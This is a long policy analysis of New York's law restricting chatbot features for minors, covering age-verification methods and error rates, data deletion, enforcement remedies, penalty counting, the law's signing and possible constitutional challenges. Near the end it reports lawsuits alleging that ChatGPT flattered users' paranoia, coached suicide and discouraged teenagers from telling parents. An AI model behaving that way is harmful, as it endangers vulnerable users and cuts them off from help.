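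Behavioral age prediction estimates a person's age from how they use a service. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and the user's stated age. ChatGPT applies teenage protections to accounts that the model classifies as likely to belong to minors. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, to confirm their age.

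New York's law requires a positive determination for each user who gets the features, so a system that only flags likely minors isn't enough. A new account with only three questions about tax law gives a prediction model little evidence of the user's age. OpenAI could use prediction for long-standing accounts and ask other users for a selfie, but from January 25 the prediction model would need its own certificate.

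Character.AI said in late 2025 that it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona's, when it closed open-ended chats to minors. Anthropic restricted its Claude app to adults. It asked users to confirm that they were 18 or older and used software to flag those who said in conversation that they were younger. An adults-only policy doesn't exempt a chatbot from Article 48, and a user's confirmation that they are an adult doesn't count as an age check.

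Email lookups are the least familiar method. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, quotes Andy Lulham of Verifymy, a company that sells them. Lulham says the company checks where people have used an email address before, such as with mortgage providers, credit card companies and utilities, and doesn't read anyone's messages. An address used to pay a gas bill for ten years almost certainly belongs to an adult.

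A phone number can work in the same way. The user has to show control of the email address or number, usually by entering a code, because otherwise a child could type in any adult's. The method is convenient for a 50-year-old homeowner, but a 19-year-old who has never had a loan or a bill may have no records to check. A child with access to a parent's inbox could also pass, unless another safeguard prevents it.

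Little public evidence shows how accurate these methods are in daily use. The Article 45 rules require operators to keep monthly figures for each method, including how many users attempted it and how many the operator later reclassified as minors. Winecoff wants future rules to require more public reporting, since laboratory tests can't show how a method performs on teenagers who badly want to pass the check.

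### A million accounts

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts in New York, 100,000 of which belong to minors, and everyone takes the age check and gets a definite answer. The number of mistakes depends on how often the check passes minors as adults and how often it classes adults as minors. An operator can usually lower one of these error rates only by raising the other, for example by moving the pass mark of a face scan.

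If the minors are evenly divided among the ages from 13 to 17, there are 20,000 of each age. A method that only just met the legal limits would pass 200 of the 13-year-olds, 400 each of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 1,600 of the 16-year-olds and 3,000 of the 17-year-olds. That is 5,600 minors, or 5.6% of the total, and more than four-fifths of them are 16 or 17.

The table combines that figure with an assumed error rate for adults, and adds a looser and a stricter setting for comparison.

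| Minors passed | Adults stopped | Minors with the features | Adults without them | Adults as a share of everyone stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 15,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 5.6% | 10% | 5,600 | 90,000 | 49% |
| 1% | 20% | 1,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

If minors are spread evenly by age, the loose setting would break the Article 45 rules. The other two settings comply, however many adults they block. Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even a modest error rate blocks many adults. In the middle row, almost half of the people the chatbot treats as minors are adults.

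A second method helps adults whom the first check wrongly stopped. If 80% of those 90,000 adults then pass a document check, 72,000 get the features and 18,000 remain without them. If 1% of the 94,400 minors whom the first check stopped also try again and pass with a borrowed document, another 944 minors get the features. Most people would probably accept that increase to give 72,000 adults access.

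The tradeoff is worse when both methods are weak. If a face scan and an email lookup each pass 15% of 17-year-olds, and their mistakes are unrelated, a 17-year-old who can try both has nearly a 28% chance of passing at least one. Each method may stay within its own limit while the system as a whole passes many more minors. This supports Winecoff's recommendation that future rules give more weight to the whole system.

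### The cost to adults

If an adult refuses every age check, the operator only has to withhold the twelve categories of features. The adult can still ask a chatbot to explain a lease, fix a spreadsheet or translate a letter. The Business Council overstated the requirement when it said the bill would put adults behind "an age verification wall" before they could use standard AI functions.

But those categories include some things adults reasonably want from an ordinary assistant. A 60-year-old with diabetes may want the chatbot to remember his medication from one week to the next, and category (f) forbids that until he has passed an age check. A novelist who wants help with an explicit scene would also have to pass a check. The council's complaint is fair for these users, since neither is looking for a companion.

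The council also warned that age checks require companies to collect sensitive data about adults as well as children. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Some of those users had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age. Appeals complicate any deletion rule because someone has to keep the document until the review is over.

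Under section 1804(2), the law's main privacy protection, an operator may use information from an age check only for that purpose and must delete it immediately after the attempt. Hughes (2026), in *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*, reports that the Article 45 rules likewise limit companies to the minimum data they need. These rules offer strong protection if companies comply, since a deleted photograph can't be stolen, but users have no easy way to confirm that a company has deleted it.

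The deletion duty has an exception for records that other laws or regulations require. Inside Privacy reports that operators under Article 45 must keep a record for at least five years showing that they attempted to check a user's age, which method succeeded, the date and the user's age status. It is unclear whether this duty extends to chatbot operators, because Article 48 adopts the "methods" but doesn't mention record-keeping. If the duty does extend to them, an operator would delete the selfie but could keep a record until 2032 that a particular account had passed a face scan.

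Anonymity is harder to protect than the photograph. People ask chatbots about debts, affairs and illnesses partly because nobody has asked for their name. If an outside company checks documents, it can keep the user's name from the operator, but the company may learn that the user wanted an adult chatbot. VerifyMy's *SAFE for Kids Act age assurance*, which describes the draft rules, says operators may use double-blind checks or zero-knowledge proofs. In a double-blind check, the checker doesn't learn which service the user wants and the service doesn't learn who the user is. A zero-knowledge proof lets a phone prove mathematically that its owner is over 18 without disclosing a birth date. Either method would answer much of the objection about anonymity, but the draft rules didn't require operators to use them.

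Users can avoid showing identity documents, but the alternatives also intrude on their privacy. They may have to provide an image of their face, or let a company search for their email address in records from lenders and utilities. Behavioral prediction requires no new document, but it analyzes how they use the chatbot. Privacy-minded users will disagree about which method is least bad, which is a good argument for section 1804's rule that operators offer a choice.

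An operator can also reduce the number of checks by turning the restricted features off for everyone and checking age only when a user asks to turn them on. The Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed this arrangement for social media platforms in its comments on the draft rules, *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), and Article 48 permits it for chatbots. If one user in ten wanted the features, the operator in the example would run 100,000 checks instead of a million. The center also suggested using data that platforms already hold.

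This would work well for a companion's romantic mode, which an adult can choose knowingly. It suits memory less well, because the man with diabetes may not realize why the chatbot has no record of his medication, and he would not welcome a request for a selfie in the middle of a medical question. People who use a chatbot without logging in would be affected most. The operator has no account in which to record that they passed, so they would have to repeat the check on each visit or accept the restricted version.

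In *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, NetChoice, the trade group behind the lawsuit, objects to the Article 45 rules on the ground that "New York doesn't need to replace parents". The objection fits Article 48 better, because only Article 48 leaves out parental consent. A 17-year-old whose parents approve of her companion app still has to wait until she turns 18 and then prove her age.

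## The text passed in June 2026: enforcement by the attorney general

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48. Section 1802 of the New York State Senate's text lets her go to court whenever it appears to her that any person, inside or outside New York, has broken the law or is about to. She doesn't need a complaint from a family or proof that a child has been hurt. If a California company announced plans to offer a virtual girlfriend to 15-year-olds in New York, she could sue before the launch.

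The attorney general can bring an ordinary lawsuit or a "special proceeding", a faster New York procedure in which a judge often decides on written evidence without a trial. She can also ask for preliminary relief, an order that stops a feature while the case continues. Such an order could matter a great deal for a product a child uses every night, because a lawsuit like the Raines' can last well over a year.

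### What a court can order

Suppose a small company sells a companion app with a romantic mode and never checks anyone's age. Over six months, 3,000 New York teenagers each pay $10 a month for it. The company takes in $180,000, including $120,000 in profit.

| Remedy | What the court orders | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stop the violation, or don't begin it | Switch off the romantic mode for everyone in New York who hasn't passed an age check |
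| Restitution | Return money or property obtained through the violation | Up to $180,000 back to subscribers |
| Disgorgement | Give up profits and other gains | The $120,000 profit, and possibly data and algorithms |
| Damages | Pay for harm the violation caused, directly or indirectly | A subscriber's therapy bills, for instance |
| Civil penalty | Pay up to $25,000 per violation | Anything from $25,000 to billions, depending on how the court counts |

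The attorney general can ask for all of these in one case, though a court would probably not take the same $120,000 twice. A final clause allows any other relief the court considers proper, which might include outside audits.

The Associated Press story in ABC News lists "shutting down the chatbot" among the possible penalties. Section 1802 doesn't mention a shutdown, but an injunction could have that effect if a company couldn't or wouldn't remove the features. A judge would more likely order the company to withhold the features from users whose ages it hadn't checked, since that is all Article 48 requires.

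The damages remedy could be important for families, but the text doesn't specify who receives the money. The attorney general sues on behalf of the people of New York, and section 1802 doesn't direct her to pass damages on to a particular child or parent. She would also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because the sponsors removed the presumption of causation in May.

### What counts as one violation

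The text sets a maximum penalty "per violation" without defining a violation. If each of the 3,000 teenagers received 200 romantic messages, and the app also claimed to have feelings and begged users not to leave, a court could count in several ways:

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's whole course of conduct | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each kind of banned feature | 3 | $75,000 |
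| Each user | 3,000 | $75 million |
| Each kind of feature for each user | 9,000 | $225 million |
| Each romantic message | 600,000 | $15 billion |

The wording best supports counting violations by user. Section 1801 makes it unlawful to provide unsafe features "to a covered user", so a company commits a separate violation for each user. The section refers to "features" in the plural, which suggests that giving one teenager three of them is still one violation. An attorney general seeking a higher count could argue that each interaction is a violation, because the definition of a feature depends on what the chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction.

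If violations were counted by operator, two days of breaking Article 47, the milder law, could cost more than six months of breaking Article 48, because Article 47 allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Legislators who had just made their list of banned features stricter are unlikely to have wanted that.

New York's general law against deceptive business practices has the same gap. It allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation but leaves judges to decide what counts as one violation. In *People v. Network Associates* (2003), a trial judge ruled against the maker of McAfee antivirus software over a notice telling customers not to publish reviews without its permission. Before setting a penalty, the judge asked how many times the company had sold software with the notice. That supports counting customers or sales, though one trial judge's approach doesn't bind other judges.

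New York's data-breach law sets penalties more precisely than Article 48, which has no cap on the total. Under the data-breach law, a company that fails to notify people can owe up to $20 per failed notice, to a maximum of $250,000.

The maximum also doesn't depend on how many children were involved, because giving the features to an adult without checking her age is a violation too. If the app in the example also had 20,000 adult subscribers, counting one violation per user would add $500 million to the maximum, even if they were all happy with the service.

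A judge is unlikely to impose $575 million on a company with $180,000 in revenue from teenagers. The words "up to" allow the court to choose a much smaller amount, which would presumably depend on the operator's size, how careful it was and how it responded to warnings. The maximum matters more in negotiations, because a company deciding whether to settle must consider the worst plausible outcome.

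### Destroying algorithms

Disgorgement under section 1802 includes "the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data". According to Yanes, Hochul's news release describes this as destroying AI models, which is evidently what the sponsors meant by "algorithm".

The idea comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo storage app about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental consent through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. WW paid $1.5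 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The reasoning is that deleting the data alone would let the company keep the improvements it had already made to its product with that data. Both companies settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that fought it. New York avoids some of that uncertainty by writing the remedy into the statute.

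A large language model is much harder to deal with than a photo app's face-recognition software. The effects of training on a conversation spread through the whole model, so engineers can't simply remove them. The reliable options are to return to a version from before the training or to retrain without the data, and retraining a leading model can be enormously expensive. The text sets no minimum amount of data, so under a literal reading, a few unlawfully obtained chats could put an entire model at risk. A judge would probably look for a more proportionate remedy, such as destroying a small add-on trained on teenagers' conversations.

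It is also unclear which data the remedy covers. If a child talks about her parents' divorce, for example, category (f) restricts only how the company uses what she says, not whether it may collect it. Because the company obtained that information lawfully, the destruction clause may not apply to it.

The clause fits better when a banned feature produced the data. If a chatbot asks a 13-year-old, unprompted, whether she is lonely, category (e) forbids the question, and the attorney general could argue that the company obtained the answer unlawfully. If the company then trained its next model on the answer, that model would be at risk too. To avoid this, a cautious operator can keep the conversations of New York minors and users whose ages it hasn't checked out of its training data, or at least record which conversations went into which model.

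Such conversations are also worth money in themselves. In *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*, state attorneys general warn that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings. Destroying unlawfully obtained data would stop a company from selling it later.

### Complaints, contracts and affiliates

The attorney general must maintain a website where the public can send complaints, information or referrals about whether a company is complying with the law. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) mentions the site as one of the law's main provisions. The text doesn't require her office to answer a complaint, investigate it or publish it.

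Complaints could still be very useful, because a parent can send a screenshot of a conversation that no outside investigator would otherwise see. A screenshot doesn't show how often the chatbot behaves that way, but the operator's records would. A separate statute, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general subpoena a business she suspects of repeatedly breaking the law.

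Section 1802 also voids contract terms that waive liability under Article 48, make it harder to enforce, or shift it to someone else in exchange for access to the product. An operator therefore can't use its terms of service to make parents pay its penalties if their son lied about his age, or require a school to pay them as a condition of using its chatbot.

The provision would have more effect if users could sue under the article. A company's terms of service don't bind the attorney general, who never agreed to them, so a waiver in them would rarely stop her from suing. Families who sue for negligence or defective design may still be bound by an arbitration clause, because the provision covers only liability "arising from a violation of this article".

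Under the rule on affiliates, a court must hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if it finds that the group purposely and unreasonably arranged itself to limit liability, and that the arrangement would frustrate recovery. For example, a parent company might set up a subsidiary with no assets to run a chatbot, then collect the subscription money itself. If the court made both findings, the state could collect the full amount owed from the parent.

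The rule requires both findings, so an ordinary subsidiary set up for tax reasons doesn't trigger it. The rule also doesn't help when an operator has simply run out of money. This is a realistic problem, since one of the best-known companion companies has already gone bankrupt.

### What a family can do

A mother whose daughter's chatbot encourages the girl to keep secrets can report it, but she cannot enforce Article 48 herself if the attorney general decides not to bring a case.

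Besides bringing an ordinary injury claim like the Raines', she might sue under New York's general law against deceptive practices, which does allow private suits. But in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the state's highest court refused to let customers use that law to enforce a separate statute that gave them no right to sue. So the mother would have to show that the company deceived her or her daughter, which is harder than showing that it provided a feature on the list.

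Leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone makes the law more predictable for companies, since one office can concentrate on serious cases. It also makes enforcement depend on that office's budget and priorities.

### Liability without fault

The attorney general doesn't have to prove that an operator intended a violation or was careless, a standard called strict liability. The Business Council objected that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot stated "I am an AI" in every conversation. It also complained that a "good-faith operator who inadvertently violates a vague provision" would have no chance to fix the problem before facing penalties. Some consumer laws allow a cure period for this, often 30 days from a warning.

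Supporters have mostly answered in general terms. Common Sense Media's fact sheet for legislators lists "holding companies accountable for non-compliance" among the bill's purposes. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) emphasized that more than 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed the bill. Neither point addresses whether a company that tried hard to comply should pay a penalty.

There are stronger arguments for strict liability. Article 47 already requires AI companions to remind users that they are not human, so a defense based on disclosure would excuse many companies just for obeying that earlier law. Intent would be nearly impossible to prove in cases of sycophancy, because developers generally don't set out to produce it. Product law already uses strict liability, so the maker of a defective heater can owe compensation without having meant any harm. The company also designs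 the product and can test it, which a 14-year-old can't do.

The comparison with heaters is imperfect because strict product liability mainly compensates injured people, whereas a civil penalty punishes. Under Article 48, a company could owe penalties for a flattering reply that injured nobody, and the rule doesn't define flattery. New York's law also lacks California's "reasonable measures" standard, so an operator can cite its testing only to ask the court for a smaller penalty.

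A cure period would make sense for the vague categories, such as personal opinions, flattery and emotional questions, where an honest company may misjudge what is allowed. It would be much harder to defend for promoting suicide, since a correction 30 days later might come too late for the child. The legislature treated all twelve categories alike. The attorney general can still send a warning before she sues.

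### The power to write rules

Section 1803 allows the attorney general to write regulations "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" Article 48. She could use this power to clarify the vaguer categories and perhaps to explain how her office will count violations. The word "may" means she has no duty to write regulations, and the law takes effect without them.

Section 1800(8)(h) also lets the attorney general add to the list of banned features. Any feature she adds would carry the same penalties as those the legislature voted on. The Business Council described the result as a "continuously moving compliance target". The argument for the power is that companies can invent new ways to simulate friendship much faster than the legislature can pass a bill.

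Courts can strike down a regulation that goes beyond what the legislature authorized. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy decision reserved for elected legislators. The attorney general has a stronger legal basis for her rules, since the legislature told her to identify features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. A rule limiting how many hours a day a teenager could use a chatbot would be more vulnerable to challenge.

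New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days before adopting it. The act allowed work on rules to begin as soon as Hochul signed it, but a proposal published in December couldn't complete the normal process by January 1. An emergency rule could take effect sooner, but only temporarily. The rules for Article 45, the social media law, took just over two years to finalize after the governor signed the law.

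### The attorney general's office by December 2026

Letitia James, who helped write Article 48, will be the first attorney general to enforce it. She won a third term in November, defeating Saritha Komatireddy, a Republican and former federal prosecutor, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026). Her new four-year term begins on January 1, the day the law takes effect, so companies can't expect a new attorney general who is less interested in enforcing it.

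On November 17 she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. StateScoop reports that the unit will help enforce the restrictions on chatbot features for children, but that its leading role is under the RAISE Act. That New York law, which also takes effect on January 1, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

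The unit has plenty of other work, with a focus on data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, according to *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026). *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report, said the office was still hiring for the unit in mid-November. Because the team is small and two new laws take effect on the same day, James will probably begin with a few flagrant cases, such as a companion app that offers sexual role-play to children, and leave less clear ones, such as compliments that may or may not break the law, for later.

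Bot Mutiny found no regulation or enforcement action under Article 48 at the end of October, and no draft rules or guidance appear to have followed by early December. The local report on the new unit directed people with complaints to the office's general website.

The same report gives June 2027 as the chatbot law's effective date, but the enacted text gives January 1. The report apparently took its date from the attorney general's announcement. A planned chapter amendment could explain the difference. The blog Bot Mutiny notes that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, which the blog's writer had not read. New York governors often use such memos to record changes they have agreed with legislators.

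If Hochul and the legislature have agreed to a delay, they still have to pass it. The legislature's regular session opens on January 6, so without a special session the law would take effect before the delay could pass. James would have little reason to sue over a violation in the weeks between, but an operator that relied on a news report instead of the statute would be taking a risk.

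## July to October 2026: veto requests, signature and reactions

Hochul took almost five months to sign the bill after the Assembly passed it on June 5. Her spokesperson had promised only that she would review it. MultiState explained in June that a New York governor can put off a controversial bill until after the November election or sign a popular one before it. A governor can also agree to sign a bill if the legislature changes the law the following year.

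On the day of the Assembly vote, the Tech Oversight Project tried to prevent such a deal by urging Hochul to sign the bill "as passed". Its director, Sacha Haworth, said that technology companies had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in other states that year. On July 1, the trade group CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill.

### CCIA's case for a veto

CCIA also objected to particular provisions, sometimes to wording the sponsors had already changed. One of its two broader arguments was that the law should protect only children under 13, the cutoff in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on collecting children's data. CCIA argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project will come across, and can judge, a wider range of material than a 7-year-old playing video games.

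That is true, but Article 48 restricts a chatbot's manner much more than the subjects it can discuss, so the 16-year-old can still do her research. A cutoff at 13 would also have excluded every identifiable child whose death supporters cited, since the youngest, Juliana Peralta, was 13. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, so CCIA's version would mainly have protected children too young to be allowed to use them.

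The lower cutoff would also have made age checks harder, because a 14-year-old would have been entitled to every feature but would have had no driver's license to prove that she wasn't 12.

CCIA had a stronger argument when it asked for rules tailored to different ages, because Article 48 treats a 17-year-old the same as a 7-year-old. Legislators could have banned sexual content and the promotion of suicide for all minors but let a 16-year-old turn on the chatbot's memory. CCIA proposed only the cutoff at 13.

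CCIA also argued that New York should find out how well Article 47 worked before adding to it. It called the bill a "separate, conflicting layer of regulation" that would arrive before anyone could measure the earlier law's effect. The Business Council had made the same argument in May, adding that the attorney general had not yet had an opportunity to enforce Article 47.

Waiting another year would have produced little to measure, because Article 47 requires no reporting on crisis referrals. The two laws also address different problems, so even perfect compliance with the referral requirement would not show legislators whether simulated friendship harms teenagers. In other cases waiting is often sensible, because a state that passes two laws in quick succession will struggle to tell which one helped.

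CCIA also wrote, incorrectly, that the bill "completely ignores" Article 47. The New York State Senate's January print already left Article 47 in force, and the June print used Article 47's definition of an AI companion. CCIA had made the same complaint, almost word for word, in its February comments.

The letter's warning about a competitive disadvantage for AI companies based in New York is also weak. Article 48 applies based on where the user is, so a company in San Francisco has the same duties toward a teenager in Queens as a company in Manhattan. The cost might be harder to bear for a small New York company with mostly local customers, but a national company would not avoid these duties by moving to New Jersey.

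Finally, CCIA suggested that the industry was already dealing with the problem. It wrote that most leading firms had committed to best practices for online safety, which a 2025 international standard now includes. It didn't explain what those practices require of chatbots that minors use for companionship.

### What Hochul signed on October 28

Hochul signed the bill on Wednesday, October 28, according to Yanes, the Associated Press story in ABC News and Fingerlakes1.com's *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026). Gioino, writing in Fortune, gives the day as Tuesday. Her article is timestamped 6 a.m. on Wednesday, so she may have written it from an advance copy of the governor's announcement.

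Hochul spoke at a Common Sense Media summit that day, according to a photo caption in BK Reader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that Hochul cited Adam Raine, which makes it more likely that his mother wrote the letter Hochul shared at the signing.

Hochul and her office described the law fairly accurately overall, but some of their statements differ from the New York State Senate's enacted text:

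| Hochul or her office | Enacted text |
|---|---|
| Minors will no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" | Operators must withhold such claims from minors, but a 17-year-old whom an approved check mistakes for an adult can still get them |
| Chatbots may no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health | They may keep it, but may not use it after twelve hours or in a later session |
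| At least one age check must not "depend solely on a government ID" | At least one must either not rely on a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the operator |
| The rules apply "in the coming months" | The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The mistake about keeping information is the most likely to mislead parents. News 12's *Hochul signs bills to fight baby monitor hacking, AI chatbot dangers* (2026) repeated it, telling viewers that the law bars chatbots from "retaining" such information. A father who believed that might assume a company had deleted what his son told its chatbot about being depressed, when the company could still have it.

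The difference over identity documents is smaller. A check that compares a passport with a selfie relies on a government ID, but not solely. The January print included the word "solely", but the sponsors had removed it by June. The governor's office may have been summarizing an old version, as CCIA had in July.

News reports also differed from the law's text. Gioino describes the banned flattery as replies "built to keep kids engaged", but the law bans flattery whatever its purpose. Stanciuc writes that the law forbids chatbots to build emotional dependency. Preventing this was probably one of the sponsors' aims, but dependency isn't one of the twelve categories, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove it.

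"In the coming months" is oddly vague for a date nine weeks away, and it would also fit the June 2027 date in some news reports. But neither the Associated Press nor LaCasse mentions an agreement to amend the law. A governor can't rewrite a bill like this one when signing it, so the Tech Oversight Project did get the bill signed as passed.

### The baby monitor law

The same day, Hochul signed a second bill, S9508, on baby monitors that send sound or video over the internet. New monitors sold in New York must have security features that keep strangers from watching or listening, and a label warning parents of the risk. The law takes effect 90 days after the signing, on January 26, 2027.

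Gioino reports that the state cited tests by the security firm Rapid7, which gave eight of nine baby monitors an F and the other a D. Rapid7 published those grades in 2015, so they are weak evidence about monitors on sale today. According to News 12, Hochul also said that earlier in 2026 anyone could view the feeds of more than a million baby monitors by visiting a website.

Manufacturers will find this law much easier to follow than Article 48. Engineers have known for decades how to password-protect a camera and encrypt its video, but nobody has a complete method for stopping a language model from flattering people.

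### Reactions to the signing

Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, accused AI companies of "reckless endangerment of our children" in a statement quoted by Yanes. In June, when the bill passed, he had said that a chatbot could turn from a homework helper into "a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach", according to Common Sense Media. That description closely matches what the Raines and Megan Garcia allege, but his group's surveys show that most teenagers' experience is different.

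Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, the state's main teachers' union, said children deserved to "learn, grow and build real human connections without technology getting in the way". Her support helps the law's defenders answer the Business Council and CCIA, which had both warned of harm to education. A teachers' union presumably wouldn't welcome a law it expected to hurt its members' students. But the part of her statement that Yanes quotes doesn't mention tutoring programs, and teachers have some interest in limiting technology that does part of their job.

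Adam Raine's parents called the law "a significant step forward to reduce the risks" to New York's children, BK Reader reports. They said Adam would still be alive if he hadn't had a harmful relationship with a chatbot, a claim OpenAI disputes in court. Common Sense Media said the parents had campaigned for the bill, according to Stanciuc. Their praise is more restrained than Steyer's, perhaps because they are seeking stronger measures in their lawsuit, such as automatically ending conversations about self-harm.

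Gonzalez said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots" to underage customers. Attorney General Letitia James promised to enforce the law while supporting responsible innovation, according to *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots*. Her promise to support innovation may reassure companies worried about penalties for an occasional compliment from a chatbot, but it doesn't bind her office.

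Opponents again raised the subject of education, with a technology industry group warning that the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools, Stanciuc reports. The law doesn't ban these tools, so this would happen only if companies found removing the restricted features too difficult or risky and withdrew their products from minors. A large company can pay for the testing and legal advice it needs to keep a tutor available, but a small one might find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 18.

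### The election and the suits against OpenAI

Hochul signed the bill six days before the November 3 election for governor. She had made restraining large technology companies a main theme of her campaign. By MultiState's reasoning, the timing suggests that she expected the bill to be popular. No legislator had voted against it, and signing it gave her an achievement to mention in the last week of the campaign.

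In mid-October, students across New York joined a nationwide "AI freeze" walkout, according to a News 12 headline. The Associated Press described growing warnings about AI and said Congress was doing little to regulate it. President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, but this was unlikely to worry New York's Democratic governor.

The signature probably mattered more for the law than the governor's race did, because a governor can't repeal a statute alone. James's reelection as attorney general mattered more for enforcement.

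Eight states had sued OpenAI about two weeks before the signing. They accused the company of breaking their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, the Associated Press reports. According to Gioino, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT feeds users' paranoia, gives them unsafe medical advice, and coaches them in suicide or violence against others, while Arizona alleges that the chatbot pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

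OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. Neither statement contradicts the accounts of conversations in the complaints.

New York did not join these suits, and Article 48 would cover only some of their allegations. Arizona's claim about discouraging teenagers from telling anyone fits the ban on encouraging secrecy and avoidance of help. Coaching someone to kill himself clearly falls under the ban on promoting suicide. But Article 48 has no general rule against bad medical advice, and in June the sponsors removed the ban on promoting physical harm to others. Encouraging paranoia might count as sycophancy if the chatbot simply agrees with a frightened user, though that would be an indirect way to address a serious harm.

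The suits also support a better argument for CCIA than the one in its letter. If eight states can sue a chatbot company under existing consumer laws, New York arguably didn't need a new one, since James could have used the state's general law against deceptive practices.

States that rely on general consumer laws have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's behavior was unfair or deceptive, and OpenAI can argue that nobody had told it what the law required. Under Article 48, James only has to show that the company provided a listed feature to a New York user without meeting the law's conditions. Companies can also see the list before they are sued, which is fairer to them, even if parts of it are vague.

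### Whether New York's law is the strongest

Steyer called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", and Bores made a similar claim at the signing. Both had helped to write or pass it. On September 10, the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had announced "the strongest child safety chatbot and social media laws in the nation". LaCasse links to that announcement but appears to give California's law the number of a Hawaii bill, SB 3001.

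Steyer's use of "strongest" is well supported if it refers to limits on what a chatbot may do. New York bans the listed features outright in ordinary assistants as well as companions, and reasonable care is not a defense.

His claim is much weaker as a description of the whole law. California's 2026 law requires companies to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to independent audits, and Article 48 requires neither. California's earlier law, SB 243, also lets injured users sue, a provision New York's sponsors gave up in May.

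If a chatbot flirted with one 14-year-old in every thousand, it would violate New York's law, but the attorney general might not find out unless a parent saw the messages and complained. An auditor in California would be more likely to find the problem first, although the company might then be able to argue that its precautions were reasonable. It isn't obvious which law would protect more children.

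Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's and California's laws were the most comprehensive so far, without ranking one above the other. Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July. Gluck also told the Associated Press that either approach could become a model for other states when their legislatures return in 2027. A state could also combine the two, adopting New York's list of forbidden features and using audits like California's to check for them.

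## Grounds on which the law could be challenged in court

Nobody appears to have sued over Article 48 by early December 2026. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued New York over two other laws in November. On November 13 it challenged a law that will make websites show warnings written by the state, according to the group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). Ten days later it asked a federal court in the Southern District of New York to stop the attorney general from enforcing the SAFE for Kids Act, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*.

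A company that wants a court to suspend Article 48 before it takes effect has reason to sue quickly. On July 27, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, five days before the ban began. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A New York judge needn't follow that ruling, and Hochul's late signature gives companies a better excuse for delay. An operator could also wait for Attorney General Letitia James to sue and then argue in its defense that the law is unconstitutional, but it would risk penalties in the meantime.

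### Whether chatbot output is speech, and whose

The First Amendment protects people and companies, not chatbots, so a challenger has to show that Article 48 restricts either the speech of the company that trained the chatbot or users' right to receive information.

The closest decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", but she declined to hold that the output was protected speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses her qualifier, "at this stage". The case settled before she or an appeals court revisited the question, so it did not resolve whether chatbot output is protected speech.

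In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had not yet given definitive guidance on that question. OpenAI has since invoked the First Amendment in a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that free speech can't protect the company's conduct.

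Readers get ideas from a language model's output even if, as opponents of protection argue, the model combines words by probability and doesn't intend to communicate anything. If output weren't speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues on similar grounds that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that otherwise the government would decide what AI may tell people. AEI, a think tank, and FIRE, a free-speech group, also criticize Conway's ruling, in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* respectively. Courts will probably protect most chatbot output, if only through the user's right to receive it.

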